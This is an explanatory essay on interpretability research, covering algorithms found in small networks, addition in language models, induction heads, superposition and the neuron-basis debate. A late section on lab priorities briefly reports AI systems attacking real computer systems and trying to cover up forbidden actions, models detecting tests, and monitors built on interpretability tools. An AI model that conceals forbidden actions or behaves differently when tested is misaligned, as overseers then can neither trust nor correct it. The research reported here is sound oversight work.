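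The last step is the weak point because ordinary neurons have no general rule for telling odd from even, so they must learn the answer for each count. A random string of 100 bits rarely contains more than 65 ones, so the network sees almost no strings with 90 ones during training.

Liu and colleagues observed the errors that this account predicts. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones from the 50% used in training, and it fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy in both cases.

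Counting the ones and looking up the count would still be a readable algorithm, since it is short and predicts the mistakes, though it isn't the algorithm for parity. The evidence for it is indirect, and Liu and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation. For each of 19 automata, the best of their 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate, but they could interpret only a few simple networks. In one of these, which tracks a walker on a line with a wall at each end, some attention heads found the most recent time the walker was at a wall, as in their theoretical solution.

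Later work on parity gives mixed results. The best parity transformer that Huang and colleagues trained was 93.9% accurate on strings of up to 50 bits and 63.2% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 bits, and they could not decompile it. MIPS extracted a correct parity program from a recurrent network, which can change state at each step.

Unusual inputs can also show that a simplified description is wrong even though it looks right. Huang and colleagues studied six networks that were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but mostly failed on much longer ones. When they required a match only on the short strings, they could simplify three of the six. Those three descriptions look correct when tested only on short strings, but they don't match what the networks do on longer ones. The researchers could not simplify the other three networks even for the short strings.

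Lee and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a program that labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. The program got every test example right, but for a list of seven 4s it counted seven and still answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols.

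### The bracket checker

A good explanation of a network can still leave out a lot, as work on bracket checking shows. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) includes a study of a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The network is right on 99.99% of random strings.

According to the initial explanation, it reads the string from right to left and applies two tests:

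- The string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- At no point, counting from the right, have there been more opening than closing brackets.

The string `)(` passes the first test but fails the second, because its last bracket opens and never closes. One attention head computes the share of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. Neurons turn these shares into yes-or-no results, and three later heads pass the results to the output.

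Causal scrubbing checks an explanation by swapping values inside the network that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Suppose a head's output depends only on whether the two counts are equal. Researchers can then replace its output on one string with its output on any other string that gives the same result on that test, and the network should do just as well. They score the network's performance after the swaps on a scale where 100% is its original loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss of 4.30 that results from shuffling its outputs at random.

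The initial explanation scored 88%, which rose to 93% when Redwood Research added that two of the heads also check whether the first bracket is an opening one. The 88% score alone would not have revealed this omission, because a nearly correct test gives the right result on most strings.

When the explanation also specified how the network computes both tests, the score fell to 72%, with a loss of 1.22. That is worse than the loss of 0.57 that a model would get by ignoring the string and always giving a 26% chance that it was balanced, which was the share of balanced strings in the data. The comparison is harsh because the original network is very confident, so each wrong swap adds a lot to the loss. Still, the researchers had a good account of what the network's parts compute and a much weaker one of how they compute it.

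Newer work supports the general picture. The program Huang and colleagues extracted for brackets nested up to four deep also starts from the shares of opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if any are unclosed, and the end of the string if none are. Language models are messier. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes their bracket errors to unreliable parts that outweigh reliable ones.

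### Writing the weights by hand

Perhaps some tasks have no readable solution that fits in a small network. One way to find out is to write the weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 do this for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting. Claude wrote a transformer's weights as code and revised the code based on the transformer's accuracy. It was not allowed to train the transformer.

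All 26 runs, two per task, reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. Most followed textbook methods. The network for the greatest common divisor, for instance, repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 8, it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4.

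To check readability, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each network in at most 200 words and then rebuild it in a new session from the description alone. Every rebuilt network was 100% accurate, but that proves little because Claude could write an accurate network without a description. Size is more informative, since the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks written without the description.

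These results show that readable weights exist for the 13 tasks. They give no evidence that gradient descent would find them, because Claude already knew the algorithms and was told to keep the networks understandable. Training might not even preserve a readable solution it started from. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* notes that ordinary training can move a network away from an algorithm written into its starting weights, so it limits how far the weights may move.

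Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, studied networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They generated these with a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, and rewarded it for simplicity as well as accuracy. It found three readable methods, only one of which they had expected. The expected method uses two neurons per number, as the Pizza algorithm does for its absolute values. Another uses the identity |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x) and needs only 17 neurons in total, one for each number and one for the plain sum.

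They also trained a network of the same size in the usual way. Its weights looked messy, and Liao and colleagues could only tentatively describe it as an irregular version of the 17-neuron method, with varying numbers of neurons per input and random connection strengths. As with the two skull networks, the same architecture allowed a tidier solution than the one gradient descent found. Here, though, the trained network had a lower loss than any of the readable ones, which helps explain why gradient descent didn't produce one of them.

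The table includes two cases from earlier sections. The shares are not directly comparable because each study used its own standard and chose its networks differently.

| Study | Task | Network | Share explained | Standard used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 62 list tasks | Smallest recurrent network found | 32 of 62 tasks | Extracted program always right |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 algorithmic tasks | Best ordinary transformer per task | 8 of 11 tasks | Program matches network on 90% of inputs |
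| Huang and colleagues | The 8 successful tasks | Ten seeds per task | 56 of 80 networks | Program matches network on 90% of inputs |
| Huang and colleagues | 17 formal languages | Best ordinary transformer per language | 9 of 17 languages | Program matches network on 90% of inputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 whole-number tasks | Transformer designed for extraction | 20 of 24 tasks | Extracted program always right |
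| Liu and colleagues | 19 automata | Shallow transformers | A few simple networks | Inspection of attention and errors |
| Redwood Research | Balanced brackets | One three-layer transformer | 93% for the outline, 72% with details | Loss recovered under causal scrubbing |
| Liao and colleagues | Sum of absolute values | One ordinary network, 48 neurons | Tentative account | Inspection of weights |
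| Wu and colleagues | Shuffles of five objects | 100 seeds, one hidden layer | 45 of 100 networks | Proof of at least 95% accuracy |
| ARC | Second-largest of ten numbers | One recurrent network, 432 parameters | 5 or 6 of 16 neurons | Clear meaning for each neuron |

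## Do large models contain what was found in small ones?

Researchers trained every network in that table for one narrow purpose. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a short number) in ordinary text, and it learns to add only because some of that text contains sums. Addition is the most direct test of whether the findings from small networks carry over, because the task is almost the same but nobody chose the network or its training data to make the result readable.

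### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with six to eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each model to add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got about 80% right and Llama about 98%.

In all three models, each number has a position on what they call a generalised helix. An ordinary helix is a circle stretched out along a line, like a spring. Here a line records the number's size, and four circles record its place in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number a becomes the values

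a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

and the model's activations for a are close to a fixed weighted sum of these. To check that the models use this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced real activations with values from the fitted helix. The replacements carried over much of the real activations' effect on the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helices through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in later layers turn the sum's helix into logits. The steps come in the same order as in the modulo-113 network, and they call the procedure the Clock.

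Each step on the circle for cycles of 10 is 36 degrees. In 36 + 59, for example, the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. Each step on the circle for cycles of 100 is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The table compares the sum with six candidate answers, as if all four circles had equal strength.

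| Candidate | Cycle of 2 | Cycle of 5 | Cycle of 10 | Cycle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.00** |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The smaller circles easily rule out the numbers nearest to 95. The closest numbers they can't rule out are 85 and 105, which differ from 95 only on the largest circle. None of the circles can distinguish 95 from 195, so the model needs the line for that.

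A model could add using the line alone, since the line records each number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the models use circles because they are more accurate, much as people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule. A little noise is enough to turn 95 into 96 on a line that runs up to 198, but those numbers are on opposite sides of the circle for cycles of 2. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's linear record of numbers was noisy enough to make addition considerably less accurate, which supports the conjecture.

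Their evidence for the name "Clock" is weaker than their evidence for the helix. They showed that the middle layers receive helices for two numbers and produce a helix for the sum, but they could not work out which trigonometric identities the neurons use. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that step, but either would produce much the same helix for the sum.

### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then trace which features raise or lower which others on a particular prompt, instead of reading the neurons directly.

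For 36 + 59, the trace divides into two main paths that run in parallel:

1. One path works with approximate sizes. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path works with last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only has to be right to within about five. The closest to 92 among 85, 95 and 105 is 95.

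The last-digit features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses them outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. This is hard to explain as memorisation of particular sums. The model seems to apply one last-digit mechanism wherever an addition is implicit.

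When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in the trace matches that description. A model learns how people explain sums from text about arithmetic, and this may have little connection with how the model does them.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They looked for the neurons that most influenced arithmetic answers in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. In the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

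The researchers matched about 91% of these important neurons to at least one simple rule. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between about 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular arithmetic problem reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of other important neurons.

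A set of rules like this could solve 36 + 59. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of answers from 80 to 100, another raises those of answers ending in 5, and a third raises those of answers from 90 to 110. Only 95 fits all three rules, so it gets the largest total increase. Real models combine many more neurons in the same way, but each neuron is less exact and adds only a little.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use an unordered collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. They also examined Pythia at several points during training and found that the heuristics accounted for most of its accuracy from early on. They did not see the late change to a different method that happens in grokking.

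### Where the accounts of addition conflict

Differences between the models can't fully explain the disagreement. The helix study and the heuristics study both used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the Llama models they used are closely related.

Much of the difference arises because the two studies examine different parts of the process. A rule such as "active when the sum ends in 5" describes what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes it. To respond to the last digit of the sum, the neuron must receive input that already combines the last digits of both numbers. The helix study describes how that input might arise in the middle layers, and the heuristics study describes how later neurons turn it into logits. A neuron that tracks a wave with a period of 10 would appear to follow a remainder rule, and one that tracks the line or the longest wave would appear to follow a range rule.

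The two paths in Claude also fit this picture. The cycles of 2, 5 and 10 identify the last digit, while the line and the cycle of 100 give the approximate size. The memorised table may be more like the waves than it seems. A feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes an answer ending in 5 has the same form as a neuron in the small addition networks, but its response is narrower. The second network that Anthropic trained would tend to produce narrow responses anyway, because its training rewards using few features at a time.

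Researchers still disagree about whether these parts amount to a general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard their result as striking evidence that models trained on general text learn mathematical algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues looked at many of the same neurons and found no algorithm. Both groups could be describing the same mechanism, since single neurons in the modulo-113 network also gave little sign of its one-line formula. But nobody has written down a formula that reproduces a language model's answers to sums.

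The models' mistakes may help to decide between the helix account and the two-path account, but errors of exactly 10 would not, because both accounts predict them. In the helix account, 85 and 105 are the closest alternatives to 95. In the two-path account, these errors occur whenever the estimate of size is too far off.

The usual tests are also harder to interpret when a model has several paths to an answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews evidence that language models produce their outputs through parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability. These mechanisms can duplicate or drown out one another, and several combinations may be able to do a task without any one mechanism being essential. Researchers can therefore remove a very important mechanism and see almost no change in performance, because others take over.

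### Adding months and weekdays

Some problems given to language models are also modular. Finding the month six months after August, for example, is addition modulo 12. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* cites several studies that found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside models. A model could find the answer by moving halfway round the circle of months, using the same kind of rotation as the small networks.

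Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The waves it uses for the sum have cycles suited to decimal numbers, not a cycle of 12.

This conflicts with an earlier interpretation of the circles. Engels and colleagues (2024) concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to do modular arithmetic, because moving weekdays and months to different positions on the circles changed the models' answers accordingly. But moving August would also change the answer if the model converted August's position to 8 and then added in base 10. The experiment therefore shows that the circle carries the input, but not that the model adds by rotating around it.

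The result is partly encouraging because a single mechanism that serves many tasks is easier to describe than a separate one for each. But it also shows how studying a small network can mislead researchers about a large one. A network trained only on months would have no decimal addition to reuse, so it might well learn to add on a circle of 12. A researcher who had seen this and then found circles of months in Llama could easily conclude, wrongly, that Llama adds on them too.

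### Induction heads

The clearest case of something that researchers found first in a small model and then in large ones is the induction head, a type of attention head. If a text contains "plum oak fern" and later "plum" again, an induction head attends from the second "plum" to the token that followed the first, "oak", and raises the logit of "oak".

Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a study of transformers with attention but no neurons. With no layers at all, such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which. With one layer, it can also use a single earlier token to adjust its prediction. Induction heads appear with two layers, because the mechanism takes two heads that work in sequence:

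1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "oak" now also carries a record that the token before it was "plum".
2. At the second "plum", a head in the second layer searches for positions with a record of "plum" just before them. It finds "oak", copies it, and raises its logit.

The second head can search for these records only if an earlier layer has already written them, so one ordinary layer is not enough. Elhage and colleagues could read both steps from the weights. They also tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Knowledge of language doesn't help with such sequences, but an induction head predicts the second half correctly.

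This description passes the tests for a readable algorithm better than any known description of arithmetic in large models. It is two sentences long, a person can follow it, and it predicts what the head will do on sequences that never occur in real text. But it covers only one component, not a whole network.

The test on random sequences is easy to automate, so researchers could look for the same heads in other models. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. All the models with at least two layers developed induction heads within a short period early in training. This makes induction heads one of the few mechanisms with good evidence that they arise regularly across model sizes and designs.

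In-context learning means using earlier parts of a text to better predict what comes next. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. The difference grew sharply during the short period when induction heads formed, then stayed at roughly the same level in models of very different sizes. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which published both papers, describes this one as exploring the hypothesis that induction heads are the primary mechanism behind in-context learning.

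The evidence for this hypothesis was strongest in the smallest models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a one-layer model could form induction heads, in-context learning suddenly improved in that model too. For large models with neurons, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. They also found heads in large models that respond to similar contexts instead of exact repeats. One helped translate between languages by attending to the next word to be translated.

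Later work still finds induction heads but gives them a smaller role in in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as "give the opposite". When the models had to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, removing the function-vector heads reduced performance more than removing the induction heads, especially in larger models. Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

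*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht and colleagues, 2025) separates heads that copy tokens exactly from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models asked to copy a text tended to paraphrase it.

Studying small models correctly led researchers to expect induction heads in large ones, but it was a poorer guide to how much of the large models' behaviour depends on them. A two-layer model has few other ways to learn from context, so induction heads account for most of that learning. Larger models learn better methods, some of which seem to develop from induction heads.

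### Five concepts in two dimensions

The other influential idea from small models gave researchers reason to expect that large ones would be hard to read. Researchers had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, from the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, neurons that matched a single clear concept seemed rare.

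Anthropic (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked why neurons sometimes match concepts and sometimes do not. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share them. The paper's toy model compresses a list of values x into a shorter list and then tries to recover it:

h = W·x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each value in x stands for one concept and is zero when the concept is absent. In one experiment, x had five concepts but h had only two numbers. When the concepts were always present, the model stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

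The pentagon works because of the cut-off at zero. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If only concept 1 is present, the five outputs before the cut-off are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each leaves only the first above zero. (Larger weights can restore it to its full size.)

If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, the outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. After the same subtraction, only the output for concept 2 remains, even though concept 2 is absent. The model can tolerate such errors because rare concepts seldom occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same trade-off, in which more corners mean more concepts but also more risk of confusion.

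The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce this kind of packing, and under what conditions, but not that real networks do it. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, not a synonym for polysemanticity. It quotes the 2022 paper's statement that the best way to validate the toy model is to check whether its predictions fit observations of polysemantic neurons. If researchers have misread those neurons, they lose the main evidence that the toy model applies to real networks.

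The idea nevertheless changed how researchers study large models. If a network packs concepts arbitrarily, reading its neurons one at a time reveals little. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 this method worked on models with billions of weights. It also filled gaps in the early work on curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors that were not visible in individual neurons, and polysemantic neurons that the method separated into simpler features. The network that Anthropic used to trace addition is related to sparse autoencoders.

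### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to explain InceptionV1 by superposition. The cat-and-car neuron responds to V-shapes, which appear in pictures of both cats and cars. *Zoom In* had also described a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not representing a car there.

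Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the last layers to flaws in the design of InceptionV1 and to weak tools. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This held across versions that differed 300-fold in size. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. The toy model would suggest that smaller networks should combine unrelated concepts instead.

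For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, an open model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs actually added related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

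As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter thezvi, the 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI, although the two are often cited together. They come from different models and different ways of judging. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, but the tools and the standard of judgement also changed between the two results.

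Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This is a serious objection because almost any two things have something in common. If an observer may search for a unifying description after seeing what activates a neuron, a high success rate partly reflects the observer's ingenuity. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how far into weak activations one looks, but thinks the exact number matters little.

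A good way to answer this objection is to test whether the descriptions make correct predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description invented to cover an arbitrary mixture would be unlikely to work this well.

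They also found that the model relies mostly on strong activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main neuron layers raised its loss by only 2.9% on average, though the effect could be large on a few inputs. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it contributes "John" to the output. The automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

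In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure covers only concepts that appear in the same place, so a neuron that served one purpose in a legal document and an unrelated one in a recipe would not count against it. The paper also reports that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different parts of a model.

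### Readable neurons are not yet readable algorithms

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, we could still miss the algorithm, because it may appear only in how the neurons combine, as in the modulo-113 network. In the study of heuristics in Llama, researchers could describe 91% of the important neurons, but they took this as evidence against an algorithm.

The length of the description is also a problem. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so describing each in 15 words would take about 4.6 million words. That is much shorter than a list of the model's 1.5 billion weights, but a person could not use it to follow the computation from input to output. It would also include little about how the neurons affect one another.

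The descriptions also would not be exact enough to run. Tigges and colleagues replaced single neurons with simulations based on their descriptions. In the range where the neurons are strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. That is impressive for one neuron, but even in ARC's 432-parameter network, small errors in each neuron's description grew when neurons built on one another. A large model has many layers in which this can happen.

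Nanda's other objection, according to Hindustan Times, is that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee even if researchers can make sense of some of what each neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects may look harmless, but combined with a neuron for something equally ordinary, such as socks, it could play a part in a dangerous plan.

Facts are an intermediate case. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This makes it easier to see which concepts the model uses, but it doesn't provide a short rule for predicting the model's answer when the neurons support different answers.

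Cammarata expects progress on whole networks as well, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He says the improved InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but he calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs. A better test would be to use a large model's readable neurons to build a procedure for one behaviour, such as addition, and check that it gives the same answers as the model, including the wrong ones. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained come closer to this for a few simple tasks.

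Readable neurons can be useful without any of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model by further training.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

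During this dispute, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to develop superposition and circuit tracing, changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking the networks into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

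Much of the argument concerns what developers now need. Models, including Lindsey's example, Claude Mythos 5.2, have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

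These reasons would apply even if every large model contained a readable algorithm, so the shift is only limited evidence about what gradient descent produces. But Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The difficulty is informative because the team had large resources, full access to its models and several years to try.

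Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by results.

The tools that Anthropic now favours can reveal what a model is computing without explaining how, which is what reverse-engineering aims to do. For example, a translation of a model's activity might show that the model has detected a test or is considering a forbidden action, but not how it got there. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

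## Are the small tasks too special to support a general conclusion?

Small models led researchers to expect induction heads in large ones, and large models do have them. A small network trained on months might have led them to expect that Llama adds months on a circle of 12, but Llama does not do this. So the value of a small network depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. People use these networks in four ways, and an objection to one use may not apply to the others.

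### Four uses of a small network

Showing that gradient descent can find a readable algorithm requires the least evidence. One network is enough, provided that gradient descent produced its weights and the explanation of them is right. The modulo-113 network meets both conditions well.

Estimating how often readable solutions arise requires a random sample from a defined population and a count of the failures. Training networks on the same task from different random seeds provides both. Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of their 100 networks trained on shuffles of five objects, so the rate for that task and design is probably between 35% and 55%. Nobody can do the same calculation across tasks, because the population of tasks hasn't been defined. Selective publication can also make readable networks seem much more common than they are. Suppose one task in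 ten gives a readable network, and thirty teams each try a different task. If only the successful teams publish, the literature will contain about three successes and no failures.

A small network can also supply hypotheses, and for this it need not be typical of anything. It only has to suggest a claim about large models that is specific enough to fail a test. Nanda and colleagues were fairly hopeful about this use. In an appendix on sudden changes in what models can do, they considered three ways the field might develop:

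1. Researchers might come to understand much of what large models do. They called this unclear, and doubted whether human-understandable explanations even exist for all of it.
2. Researchers might fully understand only small models, and use them to recognise fragments of large ones. They found this relatively plausible and gave induction heads as an example.
3. Researchers might find nothing understandable in large models, but still get useful measurements from automated analysis that no person can follow.

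Chughtai and colleagues wrote that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will carry over to the models people use, and that if it fails, researchers should focus on automated methods that work directly on large models. Their own evidence for universality was mixed, and they did not test larger models or practical tasks. They still thought that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features, from which each network learns a somewhat arbitrary selection.

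The remaining use treats a failure as evidence, since if researchers cannot explain a tiny network, a large one should be hard to explain too. ARC argues that researchers probably cannot fully understand models with billions of weights until models with a few hundred are easy to understand. Large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so ARC considers fully understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding the large ones. It thinks the field has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models", compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones.

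This inference assumes that larger networks are harder to read, which is not always true when the task stays the same. In narrow addition networks, many neurons carry a second frequency that fades as the network gets wider. ARC's own readable network for finding the second-largest number needed 22 neurons, while the trained one had only 16. A language model has room for the more readable method. The 432-parameter network therefore shows that present methods would fail on any equally tangled part of a large model, but a large model may find the second-largest number in a less tangled way. The inference is stronger for ARC's purpose, because explaining everything that affects a large model's performance would very likely mean explaining some parts that are just as tangled.

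### Exact symmetry and a short answer

Modular addition has an exact symmetry and a one-line solution. The theory of training relies on the symmetry to explain why neurons settle on single waves, so the readable result may come from the task and be weak evidence about gradient descent.

Induction heads are the best reply to this objection, because they form in models trained on ordinary text, which has no exact symmetry. The reply is only partial, because the skill itself is symmetric, in that "repeat what came next last time" works the same way whatever the tokens are. There is also some evidence that structure survives imperfect data. When Swaroop trained addition networks on data with 30% of the answers wrong, the networks never generalised, but their waves still had nearly the right relation between phases.

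A direct test would remove the symmetry and keep the short solution. For example, the answer could be a + b modulo 113 when a is smaller than b, and a + 2b otherwise. This rule still fits on one line, but adding 1 to a can now change which half applies. The symmetry would matter less than it seems if networks learned two sets of waves and a comparison, but a great deal if they learned hundreds of overlapping patches. The closest existing studies compare whole tasks, such as sorting and bracket checking, which also differ in many other ways. Their mixed results show that a readable solution doesn't require a group structure, but they don't show how much that structure helps.

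### When researchers can list every input

Researchers can check an explanation against all 12,769 possible inputs. They can also compute a Fourier transform over the whole table, which is how Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the logits. Nobody can list all the possible inputs of a language model, and the problem is worse for agents, whose inputs depend on their own earlier actions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown.

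Listing the inputs is convenient but not essential. Gross and colleagues proved strong guarantees for networks with nearly 17 million possible inputs without checking every one. ARC's networks take any real numbers as input, so their inputs can't be listed, but ARC still explained the smallest network almost perfectly. Elhage and colleagues read induction heads from the weights.

Without a list, researchers lose the ability to notice where an explanation fails. They could measure this loss by working out an explanation on one kind of input and testing it on another. Huang and colleagues did something close to this with short and long strings, and some descriptions that matched a network on the short strings failed on the long ones. A researcher who had seen only the short strings would have had no warning, so the worry is justified even for small transformers.

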